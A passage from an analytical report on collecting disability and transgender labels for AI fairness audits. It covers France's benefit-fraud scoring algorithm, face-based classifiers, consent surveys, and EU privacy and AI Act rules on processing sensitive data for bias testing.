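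Using a label as an input is sometimes justified. An exam board, for example, has to know that a candidate is blind before it can send an accessible paper. Using the label becomes a problem when it counts against the person, or when they didn't know it would affect the decision.

Leaving the label out of the model doesn't guarantee fair treatment, as Trewin's screen reader example showed. Andrus and Villeneuve observe that anti-discrimination law still mostly treats the omission as fair.

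### From the form to the finished product

The bank's label can change purpose at every stage. At collection, the wording of the form determines what the label can be used for, and "to improve our services" covers nearly anything. Andrus and Villeneuve accept that organisations often can't list every use in advance, and suggest that, as the uses become clear, they ask people whether they still agree.

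The easiest place to store a customer's answer about disability is the main customer table, where call-centre and marketing staff can also see it. The customer number links the answer to card payments, addresses and complaints. An analyst can then see which spending patterns go with disability, although this isn't necessary for the audit.

An engineer training a different model, such as one that predicts late payments, may load every available column and let the software keep those that improve its predictions. If disabled customers pay late more often, the software will keep the disability label, even if the engineer never decided to use it.

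A finished model can also be reused for a new purpose. Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed in 2019 from prisoners' demographic data and criminal records. It was meant to estimate the risk of reoffending and guide the choice of rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The data had not been gathered with such transfers or a pandemic in mind, though the new purpose may well have been humane.

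Once a collector shares a label, it loses control over how the label is used. The dating app Grindr passed users' HIV status to analytics firms, and when this became public, far fewer users recorded their status on the app. HIV counts as a disability under British equality law, so Grindr had shared a disability label that users had supplied for potential partners.

Public bodies share data too, often under broadly worded permissions. In France, anti-fraud committees bring benefit offices together with the police. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group, the police use these committees to request several thousand benefit checks a year and need only a suspicion to do so. Benefit inspectors can obtain details from police files, including files on people who dealt with the police as victims. French law also lets social agencies exchange any information useful for finding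 fraud. In November 2026 the group challenged the arrangement in court, arguing that the protocols meant to regulate these exchanges set no real limits. Benefit offices could share their records on disabled people under the same kind of permission, though the case isn't specifically about disability.

### How a disability allowance became a risk factor

The best-documented case of a disability label used as an input comes from the same benefit offices. France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), oversees payments to 13.8 million households. Its benefits include the *allocation aux adultes handicapés* (AAH), an allowance for disabled adults. The agency collected this label to pay people, not to look for bias, which makes the later change of use easier to see.

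Every month, software gives each household a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it has been overpaid, whether or not anyone intended fraud. Local offices (Caf) use the scores to choose some of the households they check.

La Quadrature du Net fought for months to obtain the formulas used until 2018. The complaint that it and 14 other organisations later filed, published by ANAS, a social workers' association among them, gives the weights in the 2014 version. Receiving the AAH and declaring income every quarter, as recipients with a paid job do, had an odds ratio of 1.90. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio multiplies them:

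$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = 1.90 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A household that would otherwise score 0.20 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 1.90 gives 0.475, or a score of about 0.32. So a disabled person who took a job could get a risk score about 60% higher than a neighbour whose file was otherwise the same.

The group also ran invented households through the formula. A couple living on the minimum wage scored 0.299, and a working couple receiving the AAH scored 0.551. Lighthouse Reports, a team of investigative journalists, estimated that checks began at around 0.60. The exact scores depend on assumptions about the rest of each household's file, so they matter less than the weight of 1.90, which is in the formula itself.

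La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* concludes that the algorithm "deliberately targets people with disabilities". The algorithm does give weight to disability, but the intention is harder to establish. Overpayments are more common where the rules are complicated and people must declare their income often, because each declaration can introduce a mistake. A statistical model would detect this pattern even if nobody meant to target disabled workers. They still bore the consequences, and the agency could have simplified the declarations instead of checking the people who had to fill them in.

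Outsiders know much less about the version in use from late 2019 until January 2026. It had 41 variables, none of which the agency had disclosed to the applicants when they filed their complaint. The applicants suspected that the AAH still counted, at least indirectly, but could not prove it.

### The agency's new score

A new version replaced it in January 2026. Cnaf says it excluded the most sensitive or contested variables and put the code online for the first time. The agency explains its choices in Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Statisticians took 12,000 randomly chosen files that inspectors had already checked and looked for what predicted an overpayment of at least €600 lasting six months or more. About 18% of the files had such an overpayment.

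The formula's developers kept a sensitive variable only if a benefit rule could explain its link with overpayments. Sex and address failed this test. Nationality would have passed, but the developers dropped it as too sensitive. Receipt of disability benefits passed but was later dropped because it did not improve the predictions enough, and the published formula has no variable for it.

That is a clear improvement for disabled workers, but it may not last. If the statisticians removed the variable only because it predicted little, it could return when the next version is built on new data. According to a later passage in the same document, however, the team set aside variables for all 26 legally protected characteristics from the start. The agency should settle which account is right, because only a decision on principle would bind the people who build later versions.

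Other variables can still affect disabled people. Many people have a legal guardian because of a disability or illness, and files managed by a guardian have an odds ratio of 0.3, a large reduction. Households that receive more than €1,400 a month in benefits have an odds ratio of 1.9 or 2.9, depending on the period covered, and some will receive that much because a member is disabled.

This may help explain a finding cited in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the applicants' court filing of 30 January. A study by the agency's own statisticians found that families receiving the allowance for a disabled child were over-represented among the top 5% of scores, under both the old and new versions. The applicants count this as evidence of discrimination against poor people, not against disabled people as such. The agency disputes that the study is reliable enough to prove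 discrimination.

The agency now plans to use disability benefits as a test variable, by measuring whether recipients are over-represented among the households that inspectors check. In Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), members of its ethics committee had recommended repeating for disability and nationality the detailed analysis already done for single parents. The same information about a person has thus been used to pay a benefit, to raise suspicion and to test whether that suspicion is fair.

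### What the French court has to decide

The agency says it needs the traits in its formula to calculate what a household is owed. La Quadrature du Net replies that this confuses two purposes. Recording a trait to pay the right benefit harms nobody, but a person is worse off when the same trait makes an inspection more likely.

The agency built the score only to find overpayments, although a household selected for a check may gain from it. The agency could argue that checking a payment is part of making it correctly, and a quarter of the money corrected across all its checks goes to claimants who had received too little.

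The score's influence is also disputed. Inspectors receive files in descending order of score but can depart from that order. Under the older version, they checked nearly all of the top 1%, according to the committee members, although 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went a year without a check. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks, under 1% of the total but almost half of those done in person. Inspectors classified 7% of the 166,000 cases as fraud.

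The applicants, including the disability organisation APF France handicap, took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more organisations had joined by January 2026, and all 25 want the court to ban the algorithm, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

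### When labels teach a machine to guess

A label used as an input to a model affects the person who gave it, but a classifier trained to predict that label guesses the trait for people who never disclosed it.

Transgender people who post videos of their transition on YouTube often do so to help others considering transition. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington turned such videos into a face recognition dataset of more than a million images of 38 people. They wanted to know whether software could still recognise someone whose face had changed during hormone therapy. Keyes and Austin (2022) traced the dataset's history in *Feeling Fixes*, an audit that relied partly on public records. They found that the researchers had used people's videos without their consent and had left copies in an unprotected online folder for years.

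A collection of faces arranged by stage of transition is close to what somebody would want for building a detector of transgender people, although the researchers were not building one. Their stated aim could be taken for a fairness goal, since face recognition that fails after hormone therapy works worse for transgender people. Fixing that failure might spare a traveller trouble at a border gate, but it would also let whoever runs the cameras out people by connecting their present faces with photographs from before their transition.

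Some studies have used sexual orientation labels directly as the target for a classifier to predict from faces. Wang and Kosinski (2018) took photographs from an American dating site and labelled people gay or straight by the sex of the partners they were looking for. Given one photo each of a gay man and a straight man, their classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time, rising to 91% with five photos of each.

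Those figures describe a choice between two men, one of whom is known to be gay. Finding gay men in a crowd is harder. The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men it rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay and 53 were straight, and it missed the other 23 gay men.

Wang and Kosinski suggested that the classifier had partly detected biological differences in facial shape. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018) surveyed 8,000 Americans and found more ordinary clues, such as make-up, glasses, beards and camera angle. Leuner (2019) blurred dating photos until little of the face was left, and a model could still tell a gay man from a straight man in 63% of pairs. The classifiers seem to have learned at least partly how gay and straight people present themselves on dating sites, which may not help them classify passport photos.

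This weakens the scientific claim more than it reduces the danger. Wang and Kosinski said they published to warn people that such software was possible, and a police force that believed them could use it even if it were inaccurate. The 53 straight men in the example would come under suspicion along with the 47 gay men. None of the people whose profiles supplied the labels had agreed to help train software to expose others.

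### Risks to the whole group

Asking each person for consent can't solve this problem, because one person's disclosure makes it easier to guess another person's label. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore discuss risks to communities separately from risks to individuals.

The search for unfairness can be used to justify more surveillance. Institutions have long collected intrusive data on the most disadvantaged groups in the name of serving them better. An audit can give a company or government a respectable reason to build systems for tracking groups, and those systems will still be there when the audit is over. The data can also harm people who are not in it. Andrus and Villeneuve point to the US immigration authorities, who bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Knowing the status of some people helped the authorities watch many more.

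Another risk is that the label comes to define the group. If a bank counts only people on a disability benefit as disabled, its fairness checks will miss disabled people who failed to qualify for the benefit. Classification can also change how people behave, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect". Someone who learns that software classifies certain clothes or gestures as queer may avoid them, or adopt them to be recognised. The next dataset then includes behaviour that the first one helped to produce. Andrus and Villeneuve acknowledge that this danger is slight for an audit that publishes only error rates. It is greater on platforms that choose what people see according to who they appear to be.

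The group may also lose control over what counts as unfair, because whoever holds the labels usually chooses the test. Britain's benefits department chose its own when it decided that two ratios pointing in the same direction were sufficient. Andrus and Villeneuve give an older example from insurance, where companies defended charging some groups more by arguing that everyone should pay for their own risk. The companies called this "actuarial fairness", which made a practice that might have looked like discrimination sound fair.

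The French agency reasons similarly when it justifies more checks on groups with more overpayments. A disabled worker might answer that the state wrote the rules that cause the mistakes. Comparing scores can't settle that disagreement, and the agency both holds the data and decides which comparisons to make. This risk remains even if nobody leaks a record or uses it for a forbidden purpose.

### Would refusing the label stop the profiling?

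Withholding a label often would not prevent profiling. A bank that sees payments to a wheelchair repair shop can guess a good deal about a customer's disability without asking, and a chatbot can do the same from something a user once mentioned. Andrus and Villeneuve note that a system can treat people as members of a group by matching their behaviour, even if nobody has named the group. If disabled customers refuse to answer the bank's question about disability, the bank may still profile them but would lose the data it needs to audit for bias against them.

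The French case supports this argument. The published formula contains no variable for receiving a disability benefit, yet families with an allowance for a disabled child are over-represented among the highest scores. The agency's statisticians could see this only because they had a record of who received the allowance.

A person's own answer is more dangerous than a guess about them. Guesses about small groups are often wrong, and a person can deny a guess much more easily than a signed form. Honest answers also make the guesses more accurate, because a classifier needs some true labels to learn from. If all members of a group refuse to answer, they can't prevent crude profiling, but they can withhold the data that would make it accurate.

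The argument from inference is a good reason to give an auditor labels for enough people to test the system, but not a reason for the bank to attach a label to every customer's account, where staff can use it for something else.

### What each safeguard can stop

Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021), in *Rebuilding Trust*, write for Queer in AI, an organisation of queer researchers. They advise developers to leave gender out unless users have agreed to a specific purpose that requires it, to rely on self-identification when they do include it, and to let users change or delete their data. This prevents the most function creep, because a company can't reuse what it never had. Once a label exists, each safeguard closes some routes and leaves others open:

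| Safeguard | Route it closes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A specific purpose, stated at collection | Reuse in a new decision or as a classifier's target | Vague wording allows almost anything, and the owner may rewrite the policy |
| Separate storage | Casual viewing by staff, and accidental use in training | The audit needs a key linking labels to results, and whoever holds the key can rejoin the tables |
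| Access logs | Secret use by insiders | They help only after the event and if someone reads them, and a new use approved by managers looks normal |
| Deletion after the audit | Later reuse, theft and government demands | It doesn't reach copies already shared or models already trained |
| A ban on the label as an input | Direct use in a decision | Other variables can stand in for it |

Encrypting or anonymizing data can prevent some misuse, but Andrus and Villeneuve warn that these safeguards do nothing about misrepresentation or people's loss of control over how others use information about them. For example, a bank could keep its customers' data secure while analyzing it for a purpose they would hate.

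Deletion is the strongest of these measures for a label gathered only for an audit, provided it happens before anyone copies the label. But an organisation can't delete a label it needs every day. The French agency, for example, has to know who is disabled to pay disability benefits. Storing that information separately from the scoring software would help, but the same agency controls both.

Publishing the code is a different safeguard. The French agency put its new formula online on 15 January 2026, and within 15 days its opponents had filed an analysis of the variables and their weights in court. If the agency put a disability benefit back into the published formula, they could find it within days. But they could not tell from a risk score's code whether someone had trained a separate classifier on the benefit records or passed the records to another agency.

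## What are disabled and transgender people willing to share, and is their consent free?

Publishing a formula lets outsiders check how an organisation uses labels it already holds. But people deciding whether to share a label must rely on what the organisation tells them, and some aren't free to refuse. Surveys and interviews suggest that disabled people share a good deal when they need help, but much less when a technology company keeps the data. Transgender people are warier of AI than most people, but there is very little evidence on when they would give an auditor their label.

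### What makes consent valid

Consent to the use of an identity label has to meet four conditions, which European data protection law also recognises:

- informed: the person knows who will hold the label, for what purpose and for how long
- specific: the agreement covers a stated use, such as testing a loan model, and no others
- free: the person can refuse without losing something they need
- revocable: the person can change their mind, and the organisation then stops using the label

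Job applicants can't easily refuse to answer a disability question, because they don't know whether the recruiter will suspect them of hiding something. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites scholars who argue that applicants may be unable to give valid consent because employers have so much power over them. In the procedure the paper describes, candidates volunteer their data to an independent third party only after the hiring process has ended. This removes the most obvious pressure, except for people who hope to apply to the same company again.

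Benefits claimants are even less free to refuse. Britain's equality questionnaire is optional, and many claimants leave it blank. But someone who needs an advance to buy food may answer for fear that a blank form will slow the claim. Applicants for the French allowance for disabled adults have to disclose their disability, because the agency can't pay the allowance without knowing who is disabled. They disclose it to get the money, so the agency can't treat the disclosure as consent to risk scoring, or even to a bias test.

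Disabled people may also have to disclose their disability to use a service. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about AI assistants such as ChatGPT. One participant tells the assistant "I'm blind" when uploading a document that a screen reader can't handle. Another blind participant discloses very little, but said they can be this cautious because they have a sighted spouse and a paid human interpreter. People without such help are less free to withhold their disability from the assistant.

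In *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, Haimson (2025) says employers, health care providers and other institutions should disclose when they use AI and let people opt out without penalty. For someone who can't read a document, a real alternative would be an accessible version that anyone could open without explaining why.

### Taking consent back after training

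If a bank has used a label only for an audit, it can delete the label when the customer withdraws consent. But if the bank then publishes new results, anyone who knows who withdrew could subtract the new results from the old ones, as in the staff survey example, and learn how the model had treated that person.

A trained model is harder to correct because each record slightly changes many of the numbers inside it during training, leaving no single entry to delete. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, which can be expensive. Engineers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that these have removed every trace of the record. Neither retraining nor unlearning changes copies that other people have already downloaded.

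Withdrawal matters most in small groups, because a trained model is most likely to expose their members. But if one member's recordings helped a speech recogniser understand people who stammer, removing those recordings could make it work less well for the others. Members still have the right to withdraw, and the organisation should explain beforehand that withdrawal can stop future use of their data but may not undo past training.

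### When other people's consent gives someone away

One person's disclosure can reveal facts about other people directly, as well as help a classifier guess them. A man who records that he has Huntington's disease, an inherited condition, also reveals that each of his children had about a one in two chance of inheriting it. They may not want to know this themselves, let alone have his employer know it.

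Colleagues can expose someone merely by answering a form honestly. Let *p* be the share of staff who are transgender, *u* the share of transgender staff who leave the gender question blank, and *v* the share of other staff who do. The chance that someone who left it blank is transgender is

$$P(\text{transgender} \mid \text{blank}) = \frac{pu}{pu + (1-p)v}$$

Suppose that 0.5% of staff are transgender and half of them leave the question blank. If 5% of other staff also leave it blank, about 5% of the blanks come from transgender people. If only 1% of other staff do, the figure rises to 20%. A blank is therefore stronger evidence that someone is transgender when more of their colleagues answer. An employer that can see who left the question blank learns something about people who never consented.

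Haimson argues that developers should be willing to listen if a community says no to AI. But a consent form records only individual decisions, and a minority's refusal doesn't stop a project that has enough other volunteers.

### What job seekers ranked and what they chose

He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries and analysed the answers of 795. They asked about schemes in which applicants would donate personal data to check hiring software for bias. Each participant saw five pairs of imaginary schemes and chose one from each pair or neither. The schemes differed in seven features:

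- the goal of the fairness monitoring
- payment
- privacy protection
- where the data would be stored
- what information the scheme collected
- who did the monitoring
- whether the data would only test the software or also help develop it

Participants then ranked the seven features by importance. The researchers compared this ranking with the choices, from which they estimated how much each option added to a scheme's appeal for each person, a number called its utility, *U*. The importance of a feature *a* is the distance between its most and least appealing options, as a share of the total for all seven features:

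$$I_a = \frac{\max(U_a) - \min(U_a)}{\sum_b \left(\max(U_b) - \min(U_b)\right)}$$

| Feature | Importance in the choices | Importance in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 23.6% | 7.8% |
| Goal of the monitoring | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Privacy protection | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Information collected | 10.8% | 17.6% |

Participants ranked privacy protection first and payment last, but payment had the most influence on their choices. He et al. suggest that people focus more on benefits once they see exactly how a scheme would protect their data.

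Given the formula, a simpler explanation is that people gave up little by choosing the weaker privacy option, which was still fairly strong. Both privacy options included anonymisation and encryption, while payment ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card. If one option had been to store names and answers unprotected, privacy would probably have mattered much more. The result therefore doesn't show that people will sell their privacy for $5.

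Participants also rated the options separately, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 100. These ratings show more directly whom people trust:

| Role | Option | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the data | Research centres | 76.9 |
| | Non-profit organisations | 72.8 |
| | Specialised companies | 56.7 |
| Monitoring fairness | Auditing agencies and regulators | 73.6 |
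| | Companies that develop hiring software | 63.5 |

Splitting the encrypted data so that no single party could read it raised acceptance from 76.2 to 86.5. The published ratings omit government, although it was a storage option in the choices, so they don't measure how people would regard a benefits office.

Participants were more willing to accept schemes that collected more data. Acceptance was 66.7 when a scheme collected only demographic data and 75.3 when it also collected qualifications and hiring decisions. Participants also preferred schemes that used the data to develop hiring software as well as test it, by 78.5 to 72.0. He and colleagues think people felt that their data would do more good. But training software on the data is the hardest use to reverse, so those running a scheme should explain this before people agree to it.

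Participants had also learned a favourable account of data donation. Before making their choices, they had to answer correctly that donations can support fairness monitoring and that a third party can monitor fairness without anyone storing applicants' full personal data. Those who answered incorrectly went back to the introduction. This helped participants understand the questions, but real applicants would get no such lesson and might not believe these claims.

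Some groups accepted weaker protection than others. Non-white participants gave anonymisation and encryption alone an average of 80.2, compared with 73.6 for white participants. People who had faced discrimination when applying for jobs gave privacy protection less weight in their choices. He and colleagues conclude that historically disadvantaged people tend to put fairness ahead of privacy, and they warn against pressing anyone to set privacy concerns aside. People who have faced unfair hiring may also accept worse terms because they need the remedy more, which would make their consent less free.

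Non-binary respondents gave more weight than men to who does the monitoring. The estimated difference was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.21, which would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single test. But only eight respondents were non-binary, and the researchers ran 14 regressions with many traits in each, so some large differences could easily be due to chance. This difference appeared only in the ranking, while in the choices non-binary respondents gave more weight to how the data would be used and less to payment.

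Eight respondents are too few to show that non-binary people care who is behind a form, though it seems plausible that they do. These respondents also can't represent transgender people as a whole. The researchers did not ask whether participants were transgender or disabled.

### Disclosing a need instead of a diagnosis

Taheri and colleagues used contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to analyse their interviews. Under this theory, passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Each transfer has five parts: the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the terms of the transfer.

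Suppose an employee tells the personnel department that she has epilepsy so that it can keep her off night shifts. She can object if the department tells her colleagues or consults the record when deciding on promotions, even if she talks openly about her epilepsy with friends. A bias audit also passes the information to new recipients and uses it on new terms, so it needs its own justification even when the employer already has the label.

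Six of the 12 participants, when asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, first described a practical instruction instead of a diagnosis. Taheri and colleagues call this disclosing "by need rather than by name". One participant told ChatGPT about using a wheelchair so that it would suggest accessible outings, but never named the underlying condition. Others named a diagnosis when they had a medical question or expected the assistant to know what the condition involved. Assistants did not always know this. One warned a participant with spinal muscular atrophy, who can't stand, not to stand up too quickly.

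This habit could help auditors, who often need a more specific label than "disabled". A question about access needs, such as whether someone uses a screen reader, may be more useful to them and require people to reveal less. This would work less well for transgender people, because a question about practical needs often can't replace one about gender identity.

Participants disagreed about whether it was easier to disclose to an assistant or to a person. Six found the assistant easier, mostly because it would not judge them. One of them would rather tell an AI than a taxi driver about being blind, because drivers had cancelled rides after finding out. Three others disclosed less to an assistant than to a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. A person could trust the assistant to help them and still distrust the company with their records.

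Two of the three who focused on the company were also among those who used the assistants least, so experience may explain part of the difference. The 12 interviewees were mostly white and comfortable with technology. Even if they had been a random sample, six out of 12 would be consistent with a true share from about 21% to 79%. The interviews show how some disabled people reason about disclosure, but not how common each view is.

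Memory features, which carry facts from one conversation into later ones, made these decisions harder. Seven participants liked not having to repeat themselves, but the assistant also used information from one task where it didn't belong. After one participant mentioned that caregivers help in the morning, the assistant added a reminder about caregivers whenever it suggested a glass of water. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant attributed a client's details to the participant.

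A "remember this" button on each message might not solve the problem. Four of the eight participants who discussed one didn't want it. One explained that users can't say in advance when a fact will become relevant. Similarly, ticking a box once to share an identity label may not capture what someone would accept in every later situation.

Sometimes users haven't meaningfully agreed to be remembered. One participant learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and had saved health-related information about 35% of the users.

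Five participants, some who disclosed freely and some who disclosed little, found it more acceptable for a company to reuse their information if the company could not link it to them and the use served a common good. A bias audit could meet both conditions. One of the five suggested that companies keep such data for no more than a year.

### Who gets to see a blind person's documents

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, provide data from a larger sample on the difference between an assistant and the company behind it. They asked 622 people who use AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, 458 of them disabled, whether they preferred AI or a human to read them sensitive material.

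| Would prefer AI to a human reader | Disabled users | Nondisabled users |
|---|---|---|
| If the tool did not save or share the images | 60% | 60% |
| If the tool shared the images with a technology company | 17% | 28% |

Hanuschock and Silverman tested the common assumption that disabled people will give up privacy in return for access. Their figures suggest otherwise, because sharing with a company put off disabled users even more than other users. The figures don't show that 83% of disabled users would refuse the tool, since someone who prefers a human reader may not have one. The question also concerned private documents, and people might feel differently about sharing a one-word label.

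The answers come from a larger survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which questioned only people who already used AI. Anyone who avoids AI altogether because of privacy fears was left out, so disabled people in general may be more cautious than these figures suggest.

### How wary transgender and disabled people are of AI

Haimson and three colleagues surveyed 742 people in the United States about their general attitudes to AI. They added transgender, nonbinary and disabled people and members of racial minorities to a nationally representative sample. The survey used a seven-point scale, where higher scores are more positive. Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025) gives the average scores for gender groups. The average for disabled people comes from a software vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *AI Attitudes Among Marginalized Populations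 in the U.S*.

| Group | Average attitude to AI |
|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | 3.84 |
| Transgender people | 4.12 |
| Disabled people | 4.68 |
| Women | 4.96 |
| Men | 5.32 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so transgender people were close to neutral on average and disabled people were mildly positive. Both groups were warier than other people, but not hostile. Disabled people who are neurodivergent or have mental health conditions were particularly negative. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots, cites a second survey that also found more negative views of AI among nonbinary and transgender people.

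The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) connects the distrust to harms such as face recognition that misgenders people. That is plausible, but experience of harm can't be the whole explanation, because Black participants were more positive about AI than white participants even though researchers have documented many cases of racial bias in AI. Haimson suggests that Black participants may be hopeful about the technology despite its harms.

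Attitudes to AI also poorly predict who will share a label. A transgender woman who distrusts face recognition might gladly tell an auditor that she is transgender to help expose the technology's errors, while a blind man who uses AI every day might not want his bank to record that he is blind.

### Does trust change how many people answer?

Far fewer Grindr users recorded their HIV status after the app's data sharing became public, which suggests that such news can discourage disclosure. The type of data also matters. He and colleagues cite research by Silber and colleagues in which 6.1% of people shared data from health apps and 24% shared data from social media such as Twitter. They also cite an experiment in which payment affected real decisions more than hypothetical ones.

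None of this shows how many more people would give an auditor their label if a trusted body asked for it, because people who rate a request as acceptable may still refuse it. The effect on an audit depends on whether the algorithm treats the people who still refuse differently from those who answer.

To test whether transgender users' willingness to identify themselves depends on who asks, a company could randomly assign users to one of two forms, identical except that one comes from the company and the other from a university. It would not know how many transgender people ignored each form, but it could compare how many identified themselves. If 0.5% of users are transgender, and 30% of them answer the company's form and 40% the university's, the forms would identify 0.15% and 0.20% of their recipients as transgender.

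The company would need about 110,000 users for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. For disability, it would need about 3,800 per form, given the 13.9% prevalence found with the current American census questions. A large employer could therefore test whether disabled staff respond better to an independent body, but only a very large platform could run the same test for transgender people.

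## What does the law permit?

Before a company could send out either form, its lawyers would have to decide whether it may ask the question. Andrus and colleagues found in their interviews that legal teams often cite privacy law when they refuse. European law restricts identity labels heavily but lets organisations use them to look for bias, and in July 2026 lawmakers extended that permission to almost every kind of AI system. The common claim that privacy law forbids fairness testing altogether is therefore wrong in Europe. The strictest American rule, found in disability rights law, bars employers from asking job applicants whether they are disabled.

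### Special category data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground to use this information, such as a contract with the person. Article 9 also prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. The categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

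Disability usually falls under health, and the regulation's preamble names it as an example. Asking about it indirectly doesn't avoid the rule, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be special category data even if they reveal a protected fact only indirectly. That case concerned published declarations of interests that named an official's partner and so could reveal the official's sexual orientation. By the same logic, a record that someone uses a screen reader is probably health data, and so is a model's guess that a customer is disabled. European companies therefore can't avoid Article 9 by inferring a label instead of asking for it.

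Article 9 does not list transgender status. A record of a diagnosis or hormone treatment is health data, but many transgender people have neither. The sexual orientation category also fits badly, because sexual orientation differs from gender identity. A lawyer can still argue that the label reveals something about a person's health or sex life, and a cautious organisation will assume that it does. If the argument fails, Article 9 doesn't restrict an auditor's use of the label, but a label that can out someone then gets only the protection of ordinary personal data, such as a postal address.

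One exception to Article 9 is explicit consent, but employers can seldom rely on it because applicants aren't free to refuse. Another is substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it. Britain, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has such a provision for equality monitoring. An organisation may process data on health, race, religion or sexual orientation to check whether groups get equal treatment. It may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person, and it must stop processing a person's data if they object in writing. The provision doesn't cover gender identity, presumably because lawmakers did not regard it as special category data.

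Privacy law did not stop Britain's benefits department from asking claimants about disability, but too few of the referred claimants answered.

### A permission written for bias testing

An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers, the organisations that develop AI systems, to process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception covered only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets benefits.

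Article 10(5) never took effect. The high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. The six conditions for using the data survived the move:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
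- The organisation limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
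- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The Omnibus extended the exception to deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, and to providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. A bank that bought its loan model from another company can therefore test it for bias against disabled customers. The lawmakers give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. These newly covered organisations may rely on the exception only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

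Concerned about this extension, Europe's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq reports that they supported making the AI Act easier to apply, provided this did not lower the protection of fundamental rights. The adopted text applies the strict necessity requirement to everyone. Its scope is still very wide because, although it limits the kind of bias an organisation may look for, it hardly limits the kind of system.

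Two of the conditions could hinder a good audit. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving labels to an outside auditor. The job seekers whom He and colleagues surveyed preferred to have research centres rather than companies store their data, but Article 4a keeps the data with the company. An independent body could collect the labels itself, but it would need its own legal ground, such as the participants' consent.

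The other awkward condition is that the labels must be deleted. Deletion is the strongest safeguard against function creep, but a company that deletes its labels after repairing a model will have to ask people for them again when it retrains the model, and some who answered the first time may not answer again.

Article 4a governs only special category data. If transgender status is not special category data, a company can use it to test for bias without meeting the six conditions, although the general rules of the GDPR still apply. A record of transgender status might then have fewer specific safeguards than a record of hearing loss, even though it could do the person more harm.

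### The privacy reform still under negotiation

A second part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR but is not yet law. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

The European Commission had proposed that a record should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The GDPR might then not have applied to an auditor who held coded disability labels but no key to the names. The member states want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Their position is safer for small groups, because a rare label can identify someone even without a name.

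Other objections concern people's ability to find out how organisations use their data. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using the GDPR's right of access, which lets people see the data an organisation holds on them. The proposal would let organisations refuse requests they can show are an abuse of that right. A disabled worker who suspects that software has put them at a disadvantage because of their disability may have no way to check except an access request.

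In *KI*, the privacy group noyb accuses the Irish presidency of the Council, which negotiates for the member states, of putting AI companies' profits before Europeans' fundamental rights in a leaked draft. The dispute is mostly about training data, but it matters here because a right to use sensitive data to build AI would be much broader than a right to use it to find bias.

### Two rulings on recorded gender

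In 2025 the Court of Justice decided two cases about gender in databases. One limits the gender data a company may demand, and the other gives people a right to correct the gender data an authority has recorded about them.

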